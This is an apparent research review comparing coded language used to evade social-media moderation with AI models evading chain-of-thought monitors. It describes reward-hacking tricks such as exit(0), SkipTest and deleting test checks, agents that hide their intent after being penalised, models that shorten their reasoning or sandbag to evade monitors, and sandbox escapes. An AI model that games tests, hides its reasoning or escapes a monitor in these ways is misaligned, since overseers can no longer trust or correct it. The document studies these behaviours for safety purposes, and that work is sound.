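The writer may also be wrong about the filter. Chinese internet users have faced keyword censorship for decades, especially on political subjects, and coded wording has since spread to non-political topics. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao looked for Chinese characters that the creators had replaced with Latin letters for no linguistic reason. Zhao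 used a language model to find possible cases, checked them by hand, and listed 2,067 altered terms.

About 80% of the channels had altered at least one term, and 15% of the videos contained an altered term. These figures are minimums because Zhao did not count emoji, omissions or substitute words. Terms for killing were altered most often, but creators still left about 94% of their occurrences unchanged. When creators did alter a term, they usually changed only the caption, and the narrator still said the word aloud.

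Zhao had no access to Douyin's moderation decisions. As a rough guide to what people think is forbidden, Zhao used two commercial tools that creators use to check their text before posting. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran them through both tools. Of 171 words that creators had altered, at least one tool flagged 61, or 35.7%. The tools also flagged thousands of words that creators had left alone. This shows that creators and the makers of these tools disagree widely about which words are risky. It doesn't show how often altered words get past a filter, because the tools checked the restored text.

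Some of the caution seems to come from a rule that does not apply to film summaries. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin enforces this against merchants. The creators still altered words like "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times. A Douyin vice-president has said that the restriction covers only e-commerce, and that the need for a substitute for "money" is a rumour. Douyin also says it can recognise sensitive words after people have altered them. If both statements are true, many of the alterations are unnecessary, and the rest may not evade detection.

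Douyin has an interest in saying so, and creators may have seen posts lose viewers for reasons the company doesn't disclose. Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation shape their wording more than actual moderation does. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that these beliefs can differ a good deal from actual moderation, and that vocabulary can follow the beliefs.

Videos with a built-in advertisement offer some support for the view that creators also respond to real rules. Creators altered fewer words overall in these videos, although Zhao expected the money at stake to make them more careful in general. But they altered 3.0% of superlatives and similar words, compared with 2.2% in videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same day. This finding is tentative because only 498 videos had such advertisements.

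Zhao found hardly any altered political terms, such as disguised versions of Xi Jinping's name. Such terms are unlikely to appear in film summaries, but Zhao suspects that creators avoid political subjects because the penalties are too severe. Strict policing can silence people instead of changing their vocabulary, so a researcher who counts code words would find few both where people speak freely and where they are afraid to speak.

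### Simulations with language models

Two studies by overlapping teams used language models to simulate users who adapt to a moderator. In both, a pair of models had to exchange information on a forbidden topic while a third model supervised them. A keyword filter checked each message before the supervisor read it. If the supervisor objected, it gave its reasons, and the pair used a log of past violations to write new instructions for themselves before the next conversation.

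*Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as users, with GPT-3.5 as the supervisor. In one scenario, each user had to convey a number between 1 and 100 without the supervisor noticing any talk of numbers. Conversations lasted longer over the rounds, and GPT-4's were as long by round 7 as GPT-3.5's were by round 17. In a simulated illegal pet sale, GPT-4 evaded the supervisor fairly consistently after about 10 rounds, and GPT-3.5 did so after about 25.

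The users' guesses about each other's information also became more accurate. But the two secret numbers in the number game were 58 and 32 throughout, so the models may have become better at hinting at those particular numbers without developing a more useful way to communicate. Conversations that the supervisor interrupted also scored zero for accuracy, so accuracy would tend to rise whenever detection fell.

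The third scenario was a forum discussion about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea. Four users had to get ten replies past the supervisor. In the first round, this took 27 attempts with GPT-4 and 102 with GPT-3.5. After ten rounds of adaptation, the averages were 11.7 and 26.7. GPT-4 had switched to metaphors and analogies, while GPT-3.5 still wrote literally and only avoided naming the subject.

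*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the variation-and-selection process into its simulation. Each user kept a pool of up to 20 written strategies and was more likely to choose ones that had worked before, with a bonus for ones rarely tried. The model sometimes combined two strategies or wrote a new one after a violation, and it discarded the weakest when the pool was full. The pool did better than an earlier version that rewrote all its instructions at once, mainly after round 35.

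Four models took part, with 15 trials per condition, 50 rounds per trial and up to five turns per round. The secret information changed each round, which removes the problem of the fixed numbers. Conversation length and accuracy again tended to rise, but unevenly. In a game about four-digit passwords, many of the models peaked around round 20, then declined and partly recovered. In the pet sale, DeepSeek V2 overtook GPT-4o on accuracy near the end.

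The supervisor still interrupted many conversations. GPT-4o, which lasted longest without detection, completed about 136 of a possible 250 turns in the pet sale and about 84 turns in the password game. Varied wording was not enough to avoid detection, since Qwen-turbo had the most varied wording in the password game but completed the fewest turns. Accuracy in that game stayed low for every model.

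Forty people then rated some of GPT-4o's dialogues. Their average scores were at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how well they understood the unstated meaning. But the raters saw only successful dialogues, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the indirect wording often seemed forced.

Both simulations are better evidence of what models can do when told to evade a supervisor than of what they would do on their own initiative. The prompts gave the users a secret to convey, said that a supervisor was watching and asked for strategies to avoid it, so a model that evaded the supervisor was doing its assigned task.

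The simulations are also limited as models of how vocabulary changes. The users mostly relied on analogies and rarely invented specialised code words. There was no larger community to copy a successful term, and the supervisor did not learn from the conversations it had missed. In the neighbourhood example, by contrast, every change of word is a response to the moderators' blocking.

### What vocabulary change needs

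To adapt their vocabulary, people need feedback about what gets caught, or at least something they take for feedback. The simulated users received an explanation of each violation, which is far more than most platforms provide. EFF, a digital rights group, criticises platforms' secrecy about moderation and compares it to "security through obscurity", the discredited practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Secrecy probably makes it harder to adapt to the real filter, but the Chinese captions suggest that people still change their words, based on rumours and guesses. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may receive a much clearer signal than a TikTok creator does, although training differs from a community in other ways.

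New code words also depend on enough speakers remaining after the blocking. Instagram removed certain tags from its search results but let many of the people who used them stay, and newcomers kept arriving. If the moderators in the neighbourhood example had removed all 70 posters after the first week, "pilgrims" would never have appeared, unless the posters had come back under new accounts. The film captions lacked political code words, perhaps because the risk was high enough to keep people away from the subject.

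Readers also have to be able to learn the new term. Fillies and colleagues' models had to guess each code word from a single sentence, and usually failed. Members of a community can see a term many times, ask what it means, or see it next to one they already know. Instagram makes this easier because a post can carry several tags, so someone who finds a post through a familiar spelling may also see the new one.

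## Does training change model reasoning in the same way?

Training can teach a model to evade a monitor, but the result usually looks different from the coded language people use. When developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the plan tends to disappear from its reasoning while some of the cheating continues. Unlike people trying to reach an audience on social media, who have to find new words, a model can often just leave the subject out. Strange vocabulary appears in some models' reasoning, but the best-known cases seem to come from training that did not punish particular wording.

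Both changes happen during reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The neighbourhood group changed its vocabulary in a similar way, by copying whichever words got past the filter, but in training the copying is automatic.

### Catching cheats by reading the reasoning

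In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it was in training. For each coding task, the model received a code repository with a missing feature and had to pass all the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. It alternated between writing out its reasoning, viewing files and editing them.

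The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for signs that the agent was skipping or tricking the tests. One version saw the agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs, while the other saw only the actions and outputs.

During training, the agent found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One was a command, "exit(0)", that quit before all the tests had run. The other, "raise SkipTest", made the testing program skip tests. Both leave a fixed string in the code, so the researchers could search for it and count how many cases each monitor missed.

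| What the monitor saw | "exit(0)" caught | "SkipTest" caught | Both tricks together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because correctly flagging a third kind of cheating counted as a false alarm. The difference in recall is large given how simple the two tricks were. A string search finds both, yet GPT-4o missed two in five cases when it could not read the reasoning.

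The monitor with access to the reasoning also caught rarer tricks. In one, similar to the date-conversion example, the agent read the test files to extract the expected answers. Baker and colleagues report anecdotally that they found few tricks the monitor had not flagged, but the 95% figure applies only to the two tricks they could search for.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

An obvious next step with a monitor this good is to penalize the model whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less capable agent. To make cheating easy to measure, they let the agent edit the tests but instructed it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This measure misses other cheats, such as storing the expected answers, but editing the tests was the one the agent learned most easily.

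The monitor in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning. Without any penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on. By halfway through, the monitor caught almost every case because the agent had become more open about what it was doing, not because the monitor had improved.

The researchers then rewarded an attempt only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. The new agent solved more tasks honestly than the first one and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero.

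OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives an example from each agent. The agent trained without the penalty writes that it can define a function that always skips the tests, and then does so. The agent trained with the penalty writes several lines of ordinary-looking debugging about a counter that goes up when it shouldn't, and ends by proposing to repair the function, "or test adapted to behavior". It then deletes the check from the test and leaves a comment about "adjusting expectation".

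OpenAI's caption fairly describes the penalised agent's reasoning as giving no clear sign that it will cheat. The last line does mention the plan, but in words that would also describe a programmer updating an obsolete test. It is a euphemism like "handle the known inputs directly". The researchers say that hacks this simple got through only because their monitor couldn't see the deleted check. Detection would have been much easier if it could.

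### How a penalty selects for silence

The result doesn't require the model to understand that anyone is watching. Suppose that an agent makes 100 attempts at a coding task, with these invented results:

| Attempt | Number | Rewarded for passing the tests | Rewarded for passing the tests and the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheat, with the plan stated | 60 | 60 | 0 |
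| Cheat, with no plan stated | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Failure | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Without the monitor, 65 of the 75 rewarded attempts are cheats, and nearly all of them state the plan. With the monitor, 5 of the 15 rewarded attempts are cheats, and none state the plan. Training makes the rewarded attempts more common, so an agent trained with the monitor should cheat less but not state its plan when it does, as Baker and colleagues found.

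How much the agent cheats depends on what other behavior training can reward. If the task were so hard that a real repair succeeded only once in 100 attempts, 5 of the 6 rewarded attempts would be silent cheats, and the penalty would mostly teach the agent to cheat silently. But if a cheat needs so much planning that the agent never manages it silently, training has no silent version to reward.

Developers can also keep the monitor out of training and use it to filter the finished model's answers. Baker and colleagues simulated this by letting each agent try a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised agent's share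 stayed low.

By the middle of training, the unpenalised agent often used all 32 attempts without producing one the monitor would accept. That is inconvenient, but the developer knows something is wrong. The penalised agent could always produce an acceptable attempt, whether or not it had cheated.

A light penalty therefore did some good, and in principle a developer could stop before the harm began. The researchers could tell when it began only because they had a separate measure of cheating. A developer with only the monitor would see fewer alarms whether the agent was becoming more honest or learning to hide its cheating.

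A more recent Google experiment found a similar change. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for the company's Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than some other part of training, caused the drop in mentions. The effect was far milder than the near-total loss at OpenAI, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

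### Penalising words and reading about monitors

How a model evades a penalty depends on what the penalty detects. Skaf and colleagues penalised particular strings, and their model learned to write substitutes, much as Instagram users respelled banned hashtags. Baker and colleagues used a language model as the monitor. It could recognise a plan in any wording, so replacing "skip the tests" with another phrase would have helped little unless the monitor misunderstood the new phrase, and their agent stopped stating the plan. In the MONA loan experiment, where the model had to pass on the applicant's nationality to score well, it came to convey the nationality through the tone of the summaries.

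A stricter monitor may therefore lead a model to use fewer coded words and leave more out of its reasoning. That would be worse for a developer, because a reader can at least notice an odd substitute word and ask about it.

What models read in training can also make them harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists fine-tuning on artificial documents as one of three procedures that made models' reasoning less monitorable, along with training against a monitor and training the model to compress its reasoning. Real training data may have a similar effect. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that training text may now include many accounts of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. It suggests this as one possible cause of Astra's greater ability to avoid monitors, but nobody seems to have isolated the effect. The closest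 human parallel is the writers of the Chinese film captions, who changed their wording because of what they had heard about moderation.

Developers sometimes apply pressure to the reasoning unintentionally. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

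Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic. It speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that the scoring programs had no access to the reasoning. These accidents make it hard to be sure that a released model's reasoning was never penalized during training.

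### Strange wording without a known penalty

One published example comes from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small number of partners in June 2026. During long attempts in a few training environments, the model began to reason in invented jargon, with unusual punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*. Anthropic found this by using other Claude models to summarise training transcripts and flag surprising behaviour, and several researchers then reviewed the results.

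One of the examples comes from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible, according to an Anthropic caption quoted on the blog of NashTech, a software company. The text strings together card symbols, arrows and labels such as "9♥-window" and "t2-dug". In the parts that can be followed, the model seems to be working out whether the period when it can use the nine of hearts begins before it has dug through a particular pile of cards. A reader who knew the puzzle and had the earlier, clearer part of the transcript could probably understand much more.

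Belshaw argues in the notes that this is compression and not a private language. The card puzzle fits that explanation fairly well. Short labels help a player who has to refer to the same piles and cards hundreds of times, and people who annotate chess games use similar shorthand. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that the model was trying to hide anything.

Compression does not explain every case. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A contributor quoted in *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that o3 wrote this way for efficiency, because there would be no reason to write the same word twice in a row. The contributor's explanation, much like Schoen's for words like "marinade", is that nothing rewarded the model for keeping to a human style.

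The return to normal language in tool calls and final answers has a simpler explanation than concealment. A tool needs a correct command and a person needs a readable answer, but the text in between only has to be useful to the model. A model that wanted to deceive a monitor of its reasoning would also do better to write normally throughout, since a page of card symbols and hyphens attracts attention.

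Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives a further reason to separate odd wording from concealment. It describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, rarely, almost completely illegible passages. But on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to carry out a harmful side task without being noticed, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. The two models were about equally able to control their reasoning on request.

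Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations and found that the model sometimes considered that a program might be grading it, and how to satisfy that program in ways the user would not want, but almost never wrote this down. Anthropic saw this most often in training environments where the grader was easy to exploit. A monitor looking for strange vocabulary would find the card puzzle but miss this unwritten reasoning.

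Mythos 5 is apparently not the only Claude model with illegible reasoning. *The Slogan Strikes Again* mentions in passing that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, has it too. The problem may not be limited to reasoning that nobody was expected to read, since people who tried early versions of Mythos 5 complained to Anthropic about dense, hard-to-follow writing.

### What models find hard to hide

If a task is so difficult that a model has to work through it in writing, the model can't leave the relevant steps out of its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025. They repeated experiments in which models' reasoning had omitted what drove their answers, but made the misbehaviour harder to carry out. The models then had to write out the relevant steps, and a monitor could see them. Models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies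 written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

This result fits with Baker and colleagues' findings. Deleting a line from a test takes almost no planning, so their agent didn't need to write anything down. Putting a monitor in the reward also gives a model help similar to what the models in the newer study needed, because the model gets many chances to learn what the monitor will miss.

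OpenAI then measured how well models can change their reasoning on request. The study, published in March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem, for example in science or programming, with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score, called CoT controllability, is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

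Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. OpenAI found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI also used a program to search for prompts that would improve control, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but models had less control the longer they reasoned. Training also seemed to reduce control. In one small open model that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, it fell to less than a tenth of its starting value.

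These results were reassuring about models that try to evade a monitor on their own initiative, but less informative about models already shaped by a penalty. Training had made the incriminating sentences less likely in Baker and colleagues' agent, so it did not have to follow an instruction to avoid a topic. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and says that direct pressure on the reasoning could make models harder to monitor even if their controllability stays low.

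### The newer models

Controllability later rose steeply across OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of reasoning traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. High controllability is not entirely new, though. Cheng adds that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had even more control than the models available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

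Astra also appears to withhold reasoning strategically. When it is misbehaving and knows that a monitor is reading its reasoning, it shortens that reasoning more than it does for ordinary tasks, and it occasionally evades a monitor that sees only the reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a researcher then at OpenAI, said that monitors that could also see the model's actions still worked reliably. Astra was also able to underperform on a test without revealing that it was doing so when researchers instructed it to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

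Astra still seems unable to hide its reasoning. In another test, it had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem while working on its main task. It could solve the problem, but a monitor that saw everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

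*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this limit is weaker than it sounds. Someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down details the plot needs, such as train times and the price of eggs, without mentioning the plot itself.

The objection seems right, and it applies to the date-conversion task. A model could list the five tested dates and their correct results under the heading "examples of the expected format". It could use this list as working memory for the fake repair, and the list would look like careful preparation. Monitoring depends on the model having to write down the incriminating part of its reasoning, which is a stronger condition than having to write something to complete the task.

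### Why monitorability is falling

OpenAI attributes the change in Astra to greater intelligence. It denies that direct pressure on the reasoning or changes to the model's architecture were responsible. In November 2026, it published a study of what drives a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control the reasoning it does write. Both abilities make a model harder to monitor.

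The first ability improved as the base model (the model before any reinforcement learning) became better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. Some architecture changes also helped. OpenAI found that the second ability can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

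In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post of 5 December 2026, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on perplexity and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and how much the finished model can do without written reasoning. draganover also warns that a looped architecture could add to the effect. A looped model sends information through the same layers more than once before producing a token, so it can do more work without writing it down. Astra uses a small amount of this technique, which OpenAI thinks has had little effect so far.

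These explanations are still disputed. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop in monitorability was too large to fit the trend in capabilities, and that it was largest on tests where the model had something to hide. The effect of reinforcement learning is also unsettled. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale used for leading models did not appear to make them less monitorable. The March 2026 study found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in a small model, while the November study found that it could increase controllability. The small model was trained only on mathematics, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards.

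UK AISI's independent tests are broadly consistent with OpenAI's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's 40-minute estimate for the mathematics that Astra can do without written working may be too high. When AISI tested the model earlier for OpenAI's report, it warned that such an estimate could be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

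AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技 reports. That 45% excludes the 64% of its test rounds in which the model refused to try. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Still, developers cannot assume that monitoring actions will make up for everything that no longer appears in the reasoning.

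Most of these trends have no parallel in the moderation of human posts. As a model's base model gets better at predicting text, the model needs to write less. A monitor then loses evidence even if training doesn't penalize plain wording and the model's wording stays ordinary.

### Training compared with a platform

Training can supply feedback more fully than it can the other conditions that let people change their vocabulary. When a monitor's score is part of the reward, the model gets feedback on every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model even if it has no information about why an attempt scored badly. Leaving the monitor out of the reward removes this direct feedback, but weaker influences may remain. For example, the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to keep certain things out of its answers could also affect its reasoning.

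For coded language to keep adapting, enough speakers also have to remain after moderators block some of them, or return under new accounts. Training doesn't depend on this, because it makes low-scoring attempts rarer but keeps the model, which enters the next round slightly more inclined to do whatever passed. But developers, unlike moderators, can discard the trained model and return to a copy saved before the problem began, provided they notice the problem.

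The third condition is a reader who can learn the code. A model reading its own reasoning meets this easily, because the training that changes how it writes also changes how it reads. No wider community has to understand its vocabulary, which may be why text like the card puzzle can move so far from ordinary language within one training run.

A model may also have no reason to make its plan understandable to anyone. A hostile poster has to communicate a message to succeed, whereas a coding agent can cheat by editing the test without mentioning it. This is probably the main reason that penalties on reasoning have led models to leave out their intent more than to express it in coded language.

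Training also differs from moderation in that a developer can often remove the model's reason to cheat, while a moderator who deletes a post about the newcomers can't easily remove the poster's hostility. After the monitor uncovered the two widespread tricks, OpenAI's researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the rate of cheating dropped quickly. Because "exit(0)" no longer earned a reward, the agent had no reason to give the command a new name.

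### Using a monitor without training against it

Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning of advanced models free of strong training pressure, even though the models may then perform slightly worse or be more expensive to run. They call this a "monitorability tax" for keeping the reasoning informative. Companies that don't want users to see crude or dangerous passages can show them a summary by a separate model instead of training the reasoning to be presentable.

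Repairing the training tasks is a safer use of the monitor's flags than penalising the model, but it is not completely safe, because developers repair only the weaknesses that the monitor finds. If a model exploits some weaknesses openly and others silently, the repairs stop training from rewarding the open cheats but not the silent ones. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect, and expect it to be much weaker than that of a direct penalty. Developers could reduce it by searching for cheats in ways that don't depend on the model's reasoning, or by using tasks like those of Baker and colleagues, in which a program can check whether the agent has edited the tests.

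It may also be possible to train a model to reason more informatively without showing its reasoning to a monitor. Bakker and Anwar reward a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, meaning that knowing the reasoning removes much of the uncertainty about what the model will do. Suppose a model fakes the date function in half of its attempts. An observer who has not read the reasoning lacks one bit of information, the answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the model will fake the function. The observer gains that bit by reading the reasoning if it always reveals which kind of repair is coming, and gains nothing if the reasoning is the same in both cases.

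This reward doesn't need a monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour, so it does not teach the model what a particular monitor overlooks. Training with it improved monitorability in all three kinds of damaged model that Bakker and Anwar tested, including one that had learned to fool a monitor. In undamaged models, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

Mutual information does not guarantee that a person can understand the text. If a model wrote "Q" before every fake repair and "R" before every real one, its reasoning would carry the full bit of information about whether a repair was fake, but a monitor would still have to work out what the letters meant.

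## Can people agree on whether a text carries hidden intent?

Researchers usually score a detector of hidden intent against labels from people who have read the text. Readers agree only moderately about hints in social media posts. They agree much more when they have detailed rules to follow, or when someone tells them what drove the text. But readers can agree and still be wrong, including about model reasoning.

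### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label the same texts will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing their actual agreement with the agreement they would reach if each handed out labels at random, at their own usual rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two raters look for hidden plans in 100 reasoning traces:

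| | Rater B flags | Rater B clears |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A clears | 10 | 70 |

The two raters agree on 80 of 100 traces. Each flags 20%, so by chance both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both would clear 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

The 80% agreement looks good mainly because most of the traces were easy to clear. Of the 30 traces that at least one rater flagged, the raters agreed on only 10. Kappa also depends on how common flags are, so comparing kappas between datasets is risky. If the raters still agreed on 80 traces but each flagged half of the 100, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

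Researchers commonly call agreement almost perfect when kappa is above 0.8 and moderate when it is around 0.5. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures that work for more than two raters.

### How Latent Hatred got its labels

ElSherief and colleagues labelled their tweets in two stages. First, crowd workers sorted tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither. The workers received definitions and examples, and had to score at least 90% on a five-question test before starting. Three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. At least two agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, and all three agreed on 45.6%.

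The 95.3% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three raters choosing among three labels fail to reach a majority only if each picks a different one. If the workers had picked labels at random in the proportions of the final dataset (about 69% neither, 26% implicit and 5% explicit), at least two would still have agreed on about 95% of tweets, and all three on about 35%. This comparison is rough because individual workers probably spread their labels more evenly, which would lower both chance figures. ElSherief and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.616, another measure of reliability, which they call moderate.

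Crowd workers could not do the second stage, sorting the implicit tweets into the six classes. In trials with three batches of about 200 tweets, they agreed less than 30% of the time. ElSherief and colleagues therefore trained three research assistants on seven small pilot batches and resolved the disagreements after each one. The assistants then labelled 150 tweets independently, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. Halfway through the remaining work, kappa was 0.55 on another 150 tweets.

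Between these checks, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets alone because the budget did not cover three opinions on every tweet. Most disagreements about a tweet's class therefore went undetected. A single assistant could also overrule the crowd workers. Of the 4,909 tweets that a majority of workers had labelled implicit hate, the assistants rejected 756 (15%) as not hateful.

Annotators agreed least on irony, with a kappa of 0.40 in the first check and 0.31 in the second. They agreed most on threats, with 1.00 and then 0.66, but threats were so rare before the researchers added more that a batch of 150 tweets would have contained about two. This much disagreement also limits how high a score any detector can be shown to reach.

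### Raters' beliefs

Some of the disagreement comes from who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Five of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swear words, so they resemble the implicit hate in ElSherief and colleagues' data.

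Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that differences in these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Conservatives also gave lower ratings (−0.44), while people who thought that hate speech does serious harm gave higher ones (0.53).

The link with racist beliefs may partly reflect overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist.

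For harmless posts in African American English, the pattern was reversed but very weak, with participants who held more racist beliefs rating the posts as slightly more racist (0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, and conservatives again found the posts in African American English more racist. In the first study, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found such posts, so a racially mixed panel might not have removed this bias.

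A majority vote hides such differences without resolving them. Suppose 60% of a pool of raters would call a post hateful. If three are drawn at random, a majority of them will call it hateful about 65% of the time, so the post's label depends a good deal on who is drawn. A detector trained on these labels can learn the raters' views. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who held fewer (0.17). They describe this analysis as a pilot, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

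A different kind of belief could affect labels for model reasoning. A rater who thinks language models can't have intentions would presumably find hidden intent less often.

### Recording opinions or enforcing a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance whether to use descriptive or prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their personal opinions and researchers keep the differences, much like in a survey. Prescriptive annotation requires every rater to apply the same written rule, whatever they think of it. A social media company that has to enforce its own policy needs the prescriptive kind. They say that researchers built most datasets without deliberately choosing either approach, so the labels are a poor record both of what people think and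 of any particular rule.

They tested the difference on 200 tweets with three groups of 20 raters.

| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no useful difference. Raters who had only that definition disagreed about much the same tweets as raters who gave their personal view, which suggests that the first group was also relying on its own opinions. A prompt that only asks a monitor or a human reviewer to look for "deception" may have the same weakness.

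Detailed guidelines would probably help less with coded language, because rules for hints are harder to write than rules for open abuse. The 200 tweets came from a collection in which about 70% of the hateful posts contain a swear word, according to ElSherief and colleagues. Their assistants reached agreement of only 0.61 after seven rounds of training, though they had more classes to choose from.

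### Why raters disagree

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. In Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive approach, a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. In the descriptive approach, it may also be a real difference of opinion, which is hard to tell from a mistake. For hidden intent, it helps to separate four causes, which the table applies to the post about bicycles that "walk off by themselves" and to the model that has to fix a date function.

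| Cause | The bicycle post | The date function | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater skims the post and misses the hint about theft | A rater overlooks one line in a long trace | More time, training or a second reader |
| Missing context | A rater doesn't know what else the writer has posted | A rater can't see whether the specification allows other dates | The rest of the thread, or the task and the finished code |
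| Differing values | Both raters see the accusation, but only one considers it hateful | Both see that the model stored the five answers, but only one considers that cheating | A written rule, or a record of both views |
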